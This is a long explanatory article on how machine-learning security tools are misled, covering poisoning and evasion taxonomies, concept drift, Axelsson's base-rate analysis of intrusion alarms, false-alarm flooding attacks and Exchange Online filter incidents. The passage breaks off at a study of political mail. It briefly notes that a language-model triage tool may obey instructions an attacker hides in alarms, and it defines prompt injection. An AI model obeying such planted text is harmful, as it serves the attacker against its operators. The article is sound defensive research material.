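# How machine-learning security tools can be misled: biased data, miscalculation and adversarial manipulation

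## How a detector learns from data, and where an attacker can reach it

Spam filters, intrusion detection systems and malware classifiers are detectors, programs that sort incoming material into harmful and harmless. A spam filter keeps unwanted or fraudulent email out of the inbox. An intrusion detection system watches the traffic on a network, or the activity on a single computer, and raises an alarm at signs of an attack. An intrusion prevention system also blocks what it flags. A malware classifier labels a file or an app as malicious or not. Many detectors now learn at least some of their rules from data instead of getting them from an engineer. Attackers can still hide from the rules, but they can also try to influence what the rules become.

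### Signatures, learned classifiers and anomaly detection

The simplest detector matches signatures, which are patterns of content, such as a particular run of bytes, that identify known attacks. An analyst studies a worm and writes down what its copies have in common, and the program checks new traffic for that pattern. This method is of little use against an attack nobody has studied yet. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) wrote in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* that researchers had turned to machine learning because experts' handwritten rules often missed novel intrusions.

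To build a learned classifier, an algorithm searches examples already labeled harmful or harmless for a rule that separates the two groups. The rule can catch a new variant that shares enough properties with the harmful examples.

Anomaly detection needs no examples of attacks. The program learns what normal activity looks like and flags whatever departs from it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a case from Google. When the price of bitcoin soared in 2017, people began using stolen credit cards and hijacked accounts to get free cloud computers for mining it. Google had not anticipated this, but an existing anomaly detector picked it up because mining uses a computer's resources so differently from ordinary work. The method's weakness is that it can also flag an honest customer with an unusual workload.

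Large services mix these methods. *The War Against Spam*, a 2007 paper by Google engineers Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, describes Gmail's defences as a combination of hand-written rules, learned rules, clustering and a running reputation score for each source of mail.

### One message through the chain

Suppose a spammer sends a large mail service a message advertising watches. The service has to decide whether the message is spam when it arrives, and may later use it to train its detector.

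The service first collects messages to train on, and anyone who can send an email, including a spammer, can add to that collection. Similarly, makers of malware classifiers often draw recent files from shared threat-intelligence platforms. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) point out in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that any user of these platforms, including an attacker, can upload files.

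Next, a person or a program has to label the message. Gmail's users do much of this work by clicking "Report Spam" or "Not Spam". Taylor and colleagues found these labels hard to learn from even when users are honest, because users click only when the filter has made a mistake, and many never click. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam, a poorly designed training procedure could treat the unreported copies as legitimate mail. Bursztein reports that spammers have also mislabeled mail deliberately, making at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

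Malware labels often come from other detectors. VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products on a file, receives about 1.8 million samples a day. In *McNdroid*, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) used those verdicts to build a collection of 858,859 Android apps. They labelled an app harmless if no product flagged it and malicious if at least four did, and discarded the rest. A classifier trained on such labels will tend to inherit whatever mistakes the antivirus products share.

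The program then reduces the message to features, which are measurable properties it can use to make a decision. For an email, these might be the presence of a word, its frequency compared with ordinary language, or counts of short character sequences. The defender chooses the features, but the sender controls many of their values. The number of features an attacker can change varies a good deal. A malware author can easily add unused space or extra function calls to a program, but removing things may break it. Yang and colleagues treat only 17 of the 2,381 features in one standard collection of Windows files as ones an attacker can change while keeping the file working.

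Training comes next. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write the usual procedure as a search for the rule *f* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ℓ(*y*, *f*(*x*)) + λρ(*f*)

In this formula, *x* is a training item, *y* is its label, and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer, summed over all the training items. The term ρ(*f*) penalises complicated rules, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, and λ sets how much that penalty counts. An outsider can rarely change the algorithm, but every training item they supply adds a term to the sum. The procedure also assumes stationarity, meaning that future items will come from the same distribution as the training items. An attacker who controls some of the training items or some of the future ones can deliberately break that assumption.

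Once trained, the rule gives each new message a score. Attackers cannot set the score, but they may be able to observe it, or at least the verdict, and adjust their material until it passes. According to *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection with language models, malware developers often submit early versions to public scanners such as VirusTotal and rework the code until nothing flags it. Taylor and colleagues considered sorting the spam folder by score, which would have helped users find misplaced mail, and printing the score in each message's header, which would have helped people who read their mail in other programs. They rejected both because either one would also have helped spammers, who regularly test whether their messages arrive.

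### Threshold, errors and response

A score becomes a decision through a threshold, the value above which the program treats an item as malicious. Two kinds of error follow. A false positive is a harmless item that the detector labels malicious; in intrusion detection it is a false alarm. A false negative is a malicious item that the detector lets through. With invented numbers, a filter that handles 1,000 messages might produce these counts:

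| | Marked as spam | Delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 200 spam messages | 190 | 10 (false negatives) |
| 800 legitimate messages | 4 (false positives) | 796 |

The detection rate is the share of malicious items the filter catches, here 190 of 200, or 95%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items it wrongly marks, here 4 of 800, or 0.5%. If the operator lowers the threshold, the filter might catch 198 spam messages but also block 24 legitimate ones, raising the detection rate to 99% and the false positive rate to 3%. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other; reducing both requires a better rule or better features. The operator can't calculate what share of the alarms is false from these two rates alone, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all events that are attacks.

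The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A single missed piece of ransomware can lock up an organisation's data. Yet Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, warn that even a fairly small false positive rate can teach users to ignore warnings. The operator sets the threshold, but an attacker can influence that choice from outside by provoking errors, and enough errors may lead an administrator to switch the detector off.

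The last step is the response. The service may deliver the message, move it to the spam folder or reject it, and an intrusion prevention system may cut off the computer that appears to have sent an attack. An automatic response can do harm even when the detector correctly recognises an intrusion. Barreno and colleagues describe an attacker who sends obvious intrusions that seem to come from a legitimate computer, so that the prevention system blocks that computer.

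### Concept drift and the retraining dilemma

The message, its label and the user's reaction may all go back into the store for the next round of training. Operators retrain because the appearance of harmful or harmless items changes over time, which makes an old detector less accurate. This change, called concept drift, can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Attackers cause some of it deliberately by reworking items that no longer get through. Taylor and colleagues saw the source and content of a determined phishing campaign change by the hour.

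Kamol and colleagues tested what happens without retraining by training several kinds of classifier on Android apps from 2013 and running them on apps from later years. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines the detection rate with the share of flagged items that really are malicious; 100 is perfect, and the filter in the table above would score about 96. One widely used method, which relies on the apps' code and declared permissions, averaged 92 on apps from 2014, 40 on those from 2016 and 2017, and 36 on those from 2018 to 2025. The spread around the two later averages was very wide, so they don't show a smooth decline, but the detector had become unreliable within three or four years. Attackers were not the only cause, because by the study's measure the features of harmless apps drifted further from their 2013 state than those of malicious apps, probably as programming tools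 and Android itself changed.

Retraining helps a great deal. In the same study, a method that selected up to 400 new apps a month for labelling and then retrained scored 96, 87 and 71 over the same three periods. The comparison isn't clean, because the learning method differed too, but the gap in the middle period is so large that fresh data probably explains most of it.

Labels cost money, so researchers try to retrain only when necessary. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared three policies: never retrain, retrain on every new batch, and retrain only when a statistical check finds that the data have changed. In one version of the check, a program learns the range of typical items in one batch and counts how many items in the next fall outside it. This version needs no labels, so it can run before anyone knows which new files the classifier got wrong. Retraining only when the data changed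 was nearly as accurate as retraining on every batch, and it required training far fewer models. But the task was to tell families of Android malware apart, which is easier to set up than telling malware from everything else.

Detectors still need retraining to stay current, even though retraining means learning from material that attackers can send. Detectors that learn continuously are the most exposed, because an attacker can influence what they learn a little at a time. Barreno and colleagues noted in 2006 that such gradual attacks may be hard to notice.

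Attackers can also manipulate the checks for drift. Yang and colleagues modelled a defender who sends the most unusual new files, 500 in most of their experiments, to a human analyst and also uses the most unusual files for retraining. To get a malicious file past this defender, an attacker has to fool the classifier and keep the file off the analyst's list. To corrupt the next version of the classifier, an attacker needs a harmless file unusual enough for the defender to select it for training. The study found that tricks that work on the classifier do not always work on the drift check, so adding the check makes the attacker's job harder in some cases. Its poisoning tests assumed that every newly added training file came from the attacker, so they show what corrupted retraining can do but provide little evidence of how often it happens.

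To reduce this risk, Bursztein recommends that operators limit how much of the training data any small group of users or addresses can supply, run the new classifier beside the old one on the same traffic before switching over, and refuse to launch a version that fails on a fixed collection of known attacks and known good content. These measures should catch broad damage, but I expect them to do less against a change that affects only one future campaign, since the fixed collection may contain nothing like that campaign.

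### Sorting the attacks

Much of the later research uses vocabulary from Barreno and colleagues. In a 2010 paper, they sorted attacks on learning systems along three independent axes, which gives at least eight classes, and illustrated them with a mail filter.

Attacks can be classified by their influence on the detector. A causative attack changes what the detector learns. Before a campaign with the line "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!", a spammer could send innocent messages reading "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that looks only at single words cannot tell the two apart, so if it learns that the innocent version is legitimate, it may let the sales pitch through. This works only if the service retrains the filter before the campaign starts. An exploratory attack exploits weaknesses in the finished filter without changing its training, for instance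 by replacing common spam words with rarer synonyms.

Attacks also differ in the security violation they cause. Integrity attacks let harmful items through as false negatives, as both of the watch seller's tricks do. Availability attacks stop the system from serving its legitimate users, usually through false positives. For example, a spammer might mix ordinary words into spam that the filter will train on, so that it learns to associate those words with spam and blocks normal mail. The same research group did this to the SpamBayes filter.

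The remaining axis, specificity, is a matter of degree. A targeted attack might try to block one particular message, while an indiscriminate one would try to block as much legitimate mail as possible.

Barreno and colleagues found few attacks in one category of the scheme, availability attacks on learning components that do not interfere with training. They suspected that an attacker who cannot influence the training data has easier ways to cause disruption. Their example is a spammer who puts a victim's address in the "From" line of a huge mailing, which floods the victim's inbox with bounces, out-of-office replies and angry answers.

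Biggio and Roli note in *Wild Patterns*, a 2018 review, that causative and exploratory attacks are better known as poisoning and evasion. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the newer terms in its official taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which places poisoning in the training stage and evasion in the deployment stage. The old and new terms don't match exactly. For example, "exploratory" also covered the flooded inbox, which isn't evasion.

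NIST keeps integrity and availability and adds privacy, for attacks that extract information about the model or its training data. Barreno and colleagues' 2010 scheme separates integrity from availability mainly by the type of error. For NIST, an integrity violation forces the system to produce the predictions the attacker wants, and an availability breakdown denies other users timely and reliable access to the system's service. Poisoning a filter so that it blocks one chosen message is therefore a targeted availability attack in the 2010 scheme, but NIST classifies targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. Papers from the two periods may label the same attack differently.

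The NIST report also makes finer distinctions. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker supplies training items but cannot choose their labels, as is usual for someone who uploads files to a threat-intelligence platform. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern in the training data and later adds the same pattern to items meant to evade detection. A separate category for generative AI includes prompt injection, which is text that a language model wrongly treats as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues observe that availability poisoning does so much damage that it usually shows up in a detector's ordinary performance figures, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against.

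### Failures with and without an attacker

Both taxonomies deal with deliberate manipulation, in which someone chooses training items or inputs to cause an error. NIST expressly excludes flaws that arise without an adversary, such as plain inaccuracy. Detectors have two common failures of this kind.

Data is unrepresentative when the examples a detector was trained or tested on differ from what it meets in use. Drift creates this mismatch over time, and so does relying on labels from the minority of users who bother to click. Using unrepresentative data can also be a reasonable choice in research. Kamol and colleagues, for example, say their collection may underrepresent settings where harmless apps heavily outnumber malicious ones.

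The other is a miscalculated error rate, where somebody measures the wrong quantity or reads a correct figure as the answer to a different question. A manager who hears "0.5% false positives" and concludes that 99.5% of alarms are real has made the second mistake, and the detector may be working as designed. Tuning can also distort a figure. Berruz Chungata and colleagues had too few samples to set some aside, so they adjusted their classifiers on the same data they used for the final test. They say the resulting accuracies are an upper bound, not what a deployed system would achieve.

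Ordinary software bugs, such as one that crashes a scanner on a malformed file, are a separate problem that affects security products whether or not they learn from data.

The remedy for unrepresentative data is better sampling, and the remedy for a miscalculated rate is better arithmetic. Manipulation calls for limits on who can contribute training data and on what outsiders can learn by probing. But poisoning works by making the training data unrepresentative, so an attack can look like a sampling error. An operator who finds that a filter has started blocking normal mail may have to trace where the training messages came from before knowing whether anyone caused this deliberately.

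## Intrusion alarms: why most can be false, and how an attacker can add more

The manager who misread a false positive rate of 0.5% committed the base-rate fallacy, which means interpreting evidence of something without considering how common that thing is. The usual example is a medical test. Suppose 1 person in 10,000 has a disease, and a test gives the right answer for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy. Among a million people, it will correctly flag 99 of the 100 who are ill and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 who are well. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being ill. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the same reasoning to computer security.

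### Axelsson's calculation

Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen users, whose computers write a million audit records (log entries) a day. He supposed that the site suffers two intrusions a day and that each leaves traces in ten records. The base rate, written P(I), is the chance that a randomly chosen record belongs to an intrusion:

P(I) = (2 × 10) / 1,000,000 = 0.00002, or 2 in 100,000

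He wanted to know P(I|A), the chance that there is an intrusion given that there is an alarm. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

P(I|A) = P(I) × P(A|I) / [P(I) × P(A|I) + P(¬I) × P(A|¬I)]

Here P(A|I) is the detection rate, P(A|¬I) is the false-alarm rate, and P(¬I) is the share of records that have nothing to do with an intrusion, 0.99998. The top of the fraction represents real alarms and the bottom represents all alarms. For a detector that catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the result is:

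0.00002 × 1 / (0.00002 × 1 + 0.99998 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.667

So about two-thirds of the alarms are real. Axelsson gives this as 66%, which the 1999 paper misprints as 0.66%.

The calculation is easier to follow in daily counts. If every ten records make up one event, the site has 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. The first three rows below are Axelsson's cases, and the last uses the same formula.

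| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 1 | 66.7% |
| 70% | 1 in 100,000 | 1.4 | 1 | 58.3% |
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 100 | 2.0% |
| 70% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 | 100 | 1.4% |

Raising detection from 70% to 100% adds only 0.6 real alarms a day, because there are two intrusions to find. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 removes 99 false alarms. Better detection is still worth having, since a 70% detector misses three intrusions in ten, but it does little to make an alarm more likely to be real.

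The absence of an alarm also provides little reassurance. With the 70% detector, an event that raises no alarm is harmless 99.9994% of the time, but the figure would be 99.998% even with a detector that never raised one.

### What Axelsson assumed

Axelsson called his basic probabilities subjective. He estimated the ten records per intrusion from an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave in system logs, but his only defense of the figure of two intrusions a day was that it did not seem unreasonable. His conclusion would hold even if that figure were ten times too low. With 20 intrusions a day, a detector that flagged every record of an intrusion but had a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would still raise five false alarms for every real one.

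Defining an event is a bigger problem. A detector that judges a user's whole day makes far fewer judgements than one that judges every ten records, so it would raise far fewer false alarms at the same false-alarm rate. Axelsson admitted in the 2000 journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, that he had avoided this problem.

He also had no data on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he used research on power stations and paper mills, which suggested that most operators stop trusting a device once half its alarms are false.

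In the journal version, Axelsson compared his target of 1 in 100,000 with published tests of real detectors. All the anomaly detectors had false-alarm rates at least ten times the target, while the best signature-based system came close to it. He doubted that the test traffic was varied enough to show how that system would behave in real use. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson later examined this weakness of such benchmarks.

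### Alarms in working security centres

A security operations centre is the team that watches an organisation's networks and decides which alarms need action. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, surveyed 20 people who do this work and interviewed 21 from seven centres, five of them in the UK. In the survey, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raise false positives and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one interviewee's estimate. Figures from the survey varied widely, with one respondent finding one real threat in every 100 alerts and another finding 50 in every 200.

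Most of that 99% were what the interviewees called benign triggers, which are alarms that correctly match a rule but have a legitimate explanation. For example, a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java will fire constantly at a company that knowingly runs them. Another interviewee described plain false alarms at a customer that sold a product called a "drop table". Every sale set off a warning of database tampering because the same words form a database command. A better-written rule could stop these false alarms, but only someone who knows the company can tell that the old Java is there on purpose.

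Interviews cannot establish how common each kind is. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, counted them at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. They obtained 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022, when the nine-person security team received an average of 134,000 a day in the earlier part of the period and 24,000 in the later part. With help from the centre's analysts, they sorted the later alerts by cause:

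| Cause | Alerts, December 2020 to July 2022 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Failed attempts | 3,948,645 | 27% |
| Benign triggers | 7,057,012 | 49% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 24% |

The 1,114 alerts in the first row came from only three attacks, and one of them, a break-in through a badly configured database, produced 1,101.

These figures fit Axelsson's conclusion but do not test his formula, because nobody counted the harmless events that raised no alarm. The share of real alerts and the base rate also depend on what counts as an intrusion. Axelsson counted attempts, and by that definition at least 27% of the centre's alerts were real, with failed attempts alone setting off nearly 7,000 a day. If only successful break-ins count, the share of real alerts drops to 0.01%, and the base rate is far lower than Axelsson guessed, because the centre recorded 11 break-ins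 in about four years. Other networks may differ a lot, because this one lets outside researchers connect from anywhere in the world.

Four of the 11 break-ins set off no relevant network alert, and the centre's team learned of them from users or other sources.

### Alarm fatigue

Axelsson predicted that an officer who saw mostly false alarms would learn to ignore all alarms, even if there were few enough to check. The 2013 theft of card data from the US retailer Target seems to fit this prediction. As Alahmadi and colleagues recount, a newly installed tool detected the malware and analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm to colleagues in Minneapolis, who did nothing. Distrust of the tool may have contributed, but one incident isn't enough to establish that earlier false alarms caused their inaction.

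Fatigue is hard to measure because the share of alerts that are false also affects analysts' scores. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) compared people who saw 50% false alarms with people who saw 86%. It measured the share of real attacks they caught, the share of their reported attacks that were real, and the time they took. *Cry Wolf* (2020) describes the design, in which each participant judged 50 alerts, of which either 25 or 43 were false. Suppose everyone recognises 80% of real attacks and wrongly accepts 20% of false alarms. In the group with 25 false alarms, 80% of reported attacks would be real. In the group with 43, only 39% would be, even if nobody was tired. The share of real attacks caught and the time taken are better signs of fatigue.

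*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, April 2026) reports a field study of how well analysts judge alarms from their own workplace. Twelve full-time analysts at one European centre judged whether each of six cases showed a real problem and explained why. Their decisions were correct 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. The 83% is less impressive because four of the cases had harmless causes, such as a scheduled scan or unstable Wi-Fi, so calling every alarm false would have been correct about two-thirds of the time. The study did not vary the number of false alarms, so it provides little evidence about fatigue. But an analyst who cannot explain why an alarm is false will have trouble fixing the rule that raised it.

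### False alarms as a weapon

An attacker can deliberately raise the ratio of false to real alarms. In the best row of Axelsson's table, the site gets two real alarms and one false alarm a day. If an attacker provokes another 100 false alarms, the real share falls from two-thirds to about 2%, although the detector is as good as before. An attacker can cause false positives by poisoning the training data, as in the attack on the SpamBayes mail filter, or by sending harmless material that looks like an attack.

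Axelsson cites a 1948 source that advised intruders to tackle an electronic alarm during working hours, when guards are used to false alarms. In 2001 two programs, Stick and Snot, set off false alarms in Snort, a free intrusion detection system, by generating traffic that matched its published signatures. Snort's developers responded by letting it ignore packets that did not belong to an established connection, which made forged traffic much less effective.

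That check would not stop the attack that Ahsan and Liu describe in *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks* (January 2026), because the misleading traffic comes over a valid connection from a device that belongs on the network. In their study, factory sensors send readings through MQTT, a common messaging protocol. The attacker already controls one sensor but does not know the detector's design or training data. That sensor keeps sending valid messages with ordinary readings, but adds padding that changes the messages' length and other measurable properties.

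Ahsan and Liu tested four published neural-network detectors trained on Edge-IIoTset, a collection of normal industrial traffic and 14 kinds of attack. About a fifth of the harmless packets use MQTT and none of the attacks do, so training favoured treating MQTT as safe. All four detectors classified the ordinary MQTT messages correctly. The researchers then sent 83,016 altered messages from one laboratory computer to another. Three detectors labelled all of them as attacks, and the fourth labelled 80.19% as attacks.

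It is unclear how much of this effect comes from the padding, because the main results include no run of unaltered messages from the same two computers, and the detectors were trained on data from a different laboratory's equipment. The detector that Ahsan and Liu examined most closely relied heavily on a checksum, an error-checking number that changes with almost any change to a packet. Such a detector might also misclassify harmless messages from unfamiliar equipment. Ahsan and Liu did not test encrypted traffic, and all four detectors came from academic research.

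The paper estimates the effect on analysts with a simulation. The simulated team spends 30 seconds on each alarm, so it can handle 120 an hour, and it receives between 115 and 119. As the share of false alarms rose to 16%, the combined waiting time for genuine alarms over a day rose from 9.49 to 11.41 hours. That total covers more than 2,000 alarms, so each waited about three seconds longer on average, although the paper presents the increase as a delay of up to two hours. In the paper's formula, false alarms also replace genuine ones instead of adding to them. In a real flood, false alarms would add to the total, and a few extra an hour would make a team this close to its limit fall further and further behind.

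Retraining the detectors on altered messages labelled as harmless solved the immediate problem but reduced one detector's accuracy to about 52%. For the detector that Ahsan and Liu studied most closely, the share of port scans identified correctly fell from 51% to zero, and the share of database attacks fell from 92% to 19%. This detector mostly mistook one kind of attack for another, so it would still have raised an alarm, but the analyst would have started with the wrong explanation.

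### Grouping, ranking and combining alarms

Merging related alarms helps when many come from one source. The Illinois database break-in set off 1,100 alerts about a single computer, and together they needed only one investigation. The centre's monitoring tool already does some merging, so an outsider who scans 200 computers may produce a single alert. But that alert omits which computers were scanned. Yang, Chen and colleagues could identify the target in only 52% of the 14.4 million alerts and had to recover others from connection logs, which the centre deletes after two years.

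The centre also blocks some sources automatically. This blocking handled 45% of alerts but left nearly 14,000 a day, and almost two-fifths of the alerts it handled were benign triggers. Automatic blocking can therefore cut off legitimate activity even when no attacker has forged intrusions to provoke it.

Ranking puts the most suspicious alarms at the top of an analyst's list. Yang, Chen and colleagues scored each computer by how rare its combination of alerts was on a given day. All three attacks they could test scored unusually high. But three attacks at one centre are too few to show how many an analyst would miss by reading only the top of the list. An attacker might also push a real attack down the list by setting off rare alarms elsewhere.

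Combining independent evidence does more to overcome a low base rate. Suppose two detectors each catch 90% of intrusions and have a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000. If their errors are independent and the system raises an alarm only when both fire, the false-alarm rate falls to 1 in a million and the detection rate to 81%. Axelsson's site would then have 1.62 real alarms and 0.1 false alarms a day, so 94% of alarms would be real, compared with less than 2% for either detector alone. Several analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues had more confidence in alarms that drew on several sources.

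It is hard to make detectors independent, though. A scheduled security scan will set off every detector that looks for scanning. Ahsan and Liu's four detectors were trained on the same data, and since three of them misclassified every altered message, all four were wrong together on about 80% of those messages. Requiring all four to agree would have removed only a fifth of the false alarms. A different kind of evidence, such as whether the sensor was behaving normally, would probably help more.

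Automated triage adds a program that dismisses some alarms and passes the rest to an analyst. If the program receives two real alarms and 100 false ones and classifies 95% of each kind correctly, the analyst sees about seven alarms on average, nearly two of them real. This saves a lot of work, but the program also dismisses 5% of the real alarms before anyone looks at them. A program that learns from analysts' past decisions may also copy their mistakes, and one that uses a language model to read alarms may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in them.

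Analysts can also reduce a rule's false alarms by adding an exclusion, which stops the rule from firing in a particular circumstance. In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) traced nine years of changes to a large public collection of detection rules. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them only 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force three years later. Of the exclusions based on a file's name or location, 64.1% would cover any program with the right filename, including an attacker's. An attacker who provoked enough false alarms might therefore gain a lasting blind spot, though Dhananjeyan and Kumaran did not look for cases of this. They advise defenders to start by reviewing exclusions that are both broad and easy for an attacker to satisfy.

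## Exchange Online and Gmail: legitimate mail blocked with no attacker involved

Mail filters act without the review that an analyst usually gives an intrusion alarm, so a false positive can mean that someone never sees a message they wanted. The recipient doesn't know to look for it, and the sender often assumes it arrived. Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, has blocked legitimate mail several times, and Microsoft has acknowledged the errors. Gmail's handling of American campaign mail is a harder case because people still disagree about whether the filter was wrong.

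### Adobe and Gmail messages, April and May 2025

On 22 April 2025 Exchange Online began marking legitimate messages as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe's services, and continued for 50 hours. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*, Microsoft blamed a machine-learning model that had flagged the messages "due to their similarity to email messages used in spam attacks". Microsoft did not say how many people were affected, only that they were some of the users on one part of its infrastructure. To repair the damage, it ran a process it calls Replay Time Travel on the affected links.

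The error also exposed private documents. Microsoft Defender XDR, a related security product, was flagging the same kind of Adobe link as malicious. Submissions of these links to ANY.RUN, a service that analyses suspicious files and links, rose sharply. ANY.RUN found that users had uploaded more than a thousand Adobe files containing sensitive data from hundreds of companies, and it made its analyses of them private to stop the leak.

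On 25 April, a day after the Adobe incident ended, customers noticed that Exchange Online was treating mail from Gmail accounts as spam. BornCity's *Exchange Online* reports that Microsoft again blamed a machine-learning model (incident EX1064599) and had reverted to the previous version by 1 May. Since the old version worked, the trigger was probably a change in the model rather than in the mail.

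Microsoft had given a similar explanation in December 2024, when Exchange Online flagged customers' outgoing messages as spam. In the notice reproduced in AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024), Microsoft attributed the problem to a recent change to "our model" but did not specify whether that model learned from data.

### The link rule of February 2026

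The next large incident began in September 2025, when Microsoft's anti-spam system started flagging web addresses that contained other web addresses. Cybersecurity News reports that users could not open these links in email or in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, and that administrators received false warnings about malicious clicks.

In a longer failure, Exchange Online quarantined legitimate mail as phishing (fraudulent mail meant to steal passwords or money) from 00:26 UTC on 5 February 2026 until 14:00 on 12 February, according to Microsoft's final notice, *EX1227432* (2026). The notice gives the preliminary cause as an updated rule for web addresses, intended to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing.

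Microsoft was slow to repair the fault. The running updates in IsDown's *Some users' legitimate email messages may be marked as phishing and quarantined* (2026) start about 15 hours after the fault did. Engineers soon put the affected links on an allow list, and by the next morning they expected new messages to get through. But on 7 February some customers reported new quarantines. An allow list corrects only the links added to it, so the faulty rule may have kept flagging others. On 9 February the engineers ran into a problem with unblocking links, which they had to fix before they could release the quarantined mail. Microsoft did not confirm until 12 February that the fault had stopped affecting new messages.

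In its early updates on the cause, Microsoft mentioned only "ever-evolving criteria" for suspicious mail, which could describe a learned model. According to *Microsoft: Anti-phishing rules mistakenly blocked emails, Teams messages* (2026), it later reported a logic error in a heuristic system, which works by rules of thumb. The error had flagged thousands of legitimate web addresses, and further bugs delayed the return to the old rules. Microsoft did not call this a machine-learning fault or disclose how many users it affected.

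According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails*, the filter labelled the messages "high confidence phishing", which overrides most of the exceptions a customer can set. Administrators therefore had to release messages by hand or wait for Microsoft.

Reports from later in 2026 are harder to interpret. In May an administrator described hundreds of wrongly quarantined messages a day at a single organisation, with no known cause (evgeni, 2026, *Exchange Online*). Since 5 November Microsoft's free consumer services, including Outlook.com and Hotmail, have rejected some legitimate business mail. Capstone Technologies Group's *Microsoft Email Security Blocks Legitimate Business Mail Unexpectedly* reports that most of the rejected mail comes from domains without a DMARC record, which specifies how receiving servers should treat mail that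 fails sender checks. Some correctly configured domains have also had mail rejected, and Microsoft has not confirmed whether the cause is a bug or a new policy.

### Why honest mail resembles an attack

Attackers unintentionally helped cause Exchange Online to block Adobe's mail, because they imitate trusted senders and use the same services as honest companies. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes a campaign that sent fake notices of Microsoft outages to organisations in many industries. The notices included an incident number in Microsoft's own format, and their links ran through SendGrid, a legitimate bulk-mail service (Alaa, *Fake Microsoft 365 Outage Notices Push Credential Phishing*). A filter that learned to block everything with those features would also block some genuine notices.

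A harmless feature can quickly become suspicious, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a mail service receives 10,000 genuine messages with Adobe links each day and 100 spam messages with similar links. Only 1% of the mail with these links is spam, so the link is almost useless for identifying spam. Then a spammer sends 40,000 messages with such links in one day. Now 80% of the mail with these links is spam, and a model trained on that day's mail could learn to treat the link as strong evidence of spam. If it relies on the link alone, it will block all 10,000 genuine messages along with the spam. To tell them apart, it needs some other feature, such as the sender's history, and closer imitations of genuine mail leave fewer such features. Microsoft's explanation of the Adobe incident fits this pattern, though its notice does not identify the features that misled the model.

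The damage is widespread because many organisations depend on the same central filter. If each ran its own, the filters would make different mistakes, and a supplier whose invoice was blocked by one customer could still reach the others. With a shared filter, the supplier may lose contact with many customers on the same day. An average error rate doesn't show how errors are concentrated. Wrongly blocking one message in 1,000 is a nuisance if the errors are spread evenly over the year, but if they all fall on one sender in a single week, they can stop that business from collecting payments.

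Central control also makes some repairs easier, since Microsoft could restore the old model for everyone at once. Testing a new version against a fixed collection of legitimate mail, as Bursztein recommends, would probably expose a fault as broad as the one that affected Gmail senders. It would be less likely to catch a rule that misclassifies a few thousand addresses among the many millions in use.

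Giving customers more power to override the filter also makes it easier for malicious email to get through. Touil (2026) reports in *Microsoft: Exceptions Let Spoofed Email Past Failed Checks* that Microsoft found customers' own exceptions applied to 63% of the emails that impersonated business services in September 2026. Customers may have created many of those exceptions as a sensible response to false positives. Microsoft closes this gap by overriding the exceptions for high-confidence phishing, but in February 2026 the same policy left customers with no quick way around Microsoft's mistake.

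### Campaign mail in the 2020 US election

Everyone agreed that the messages blocked in the Exchange Online incidents were legitimate. Political fundraising mail is different because one subscriber may want a message that another considers spam. Google's engineers have defined spam as whatever the user does not want, so the correct label depends on the recipient.

In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues at North Carolina State University measured how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated such mail. They opened 102 new accounts, 34 on each service, and signed them up for emails from two presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. They collected 318,108 messages between July and November 2020.

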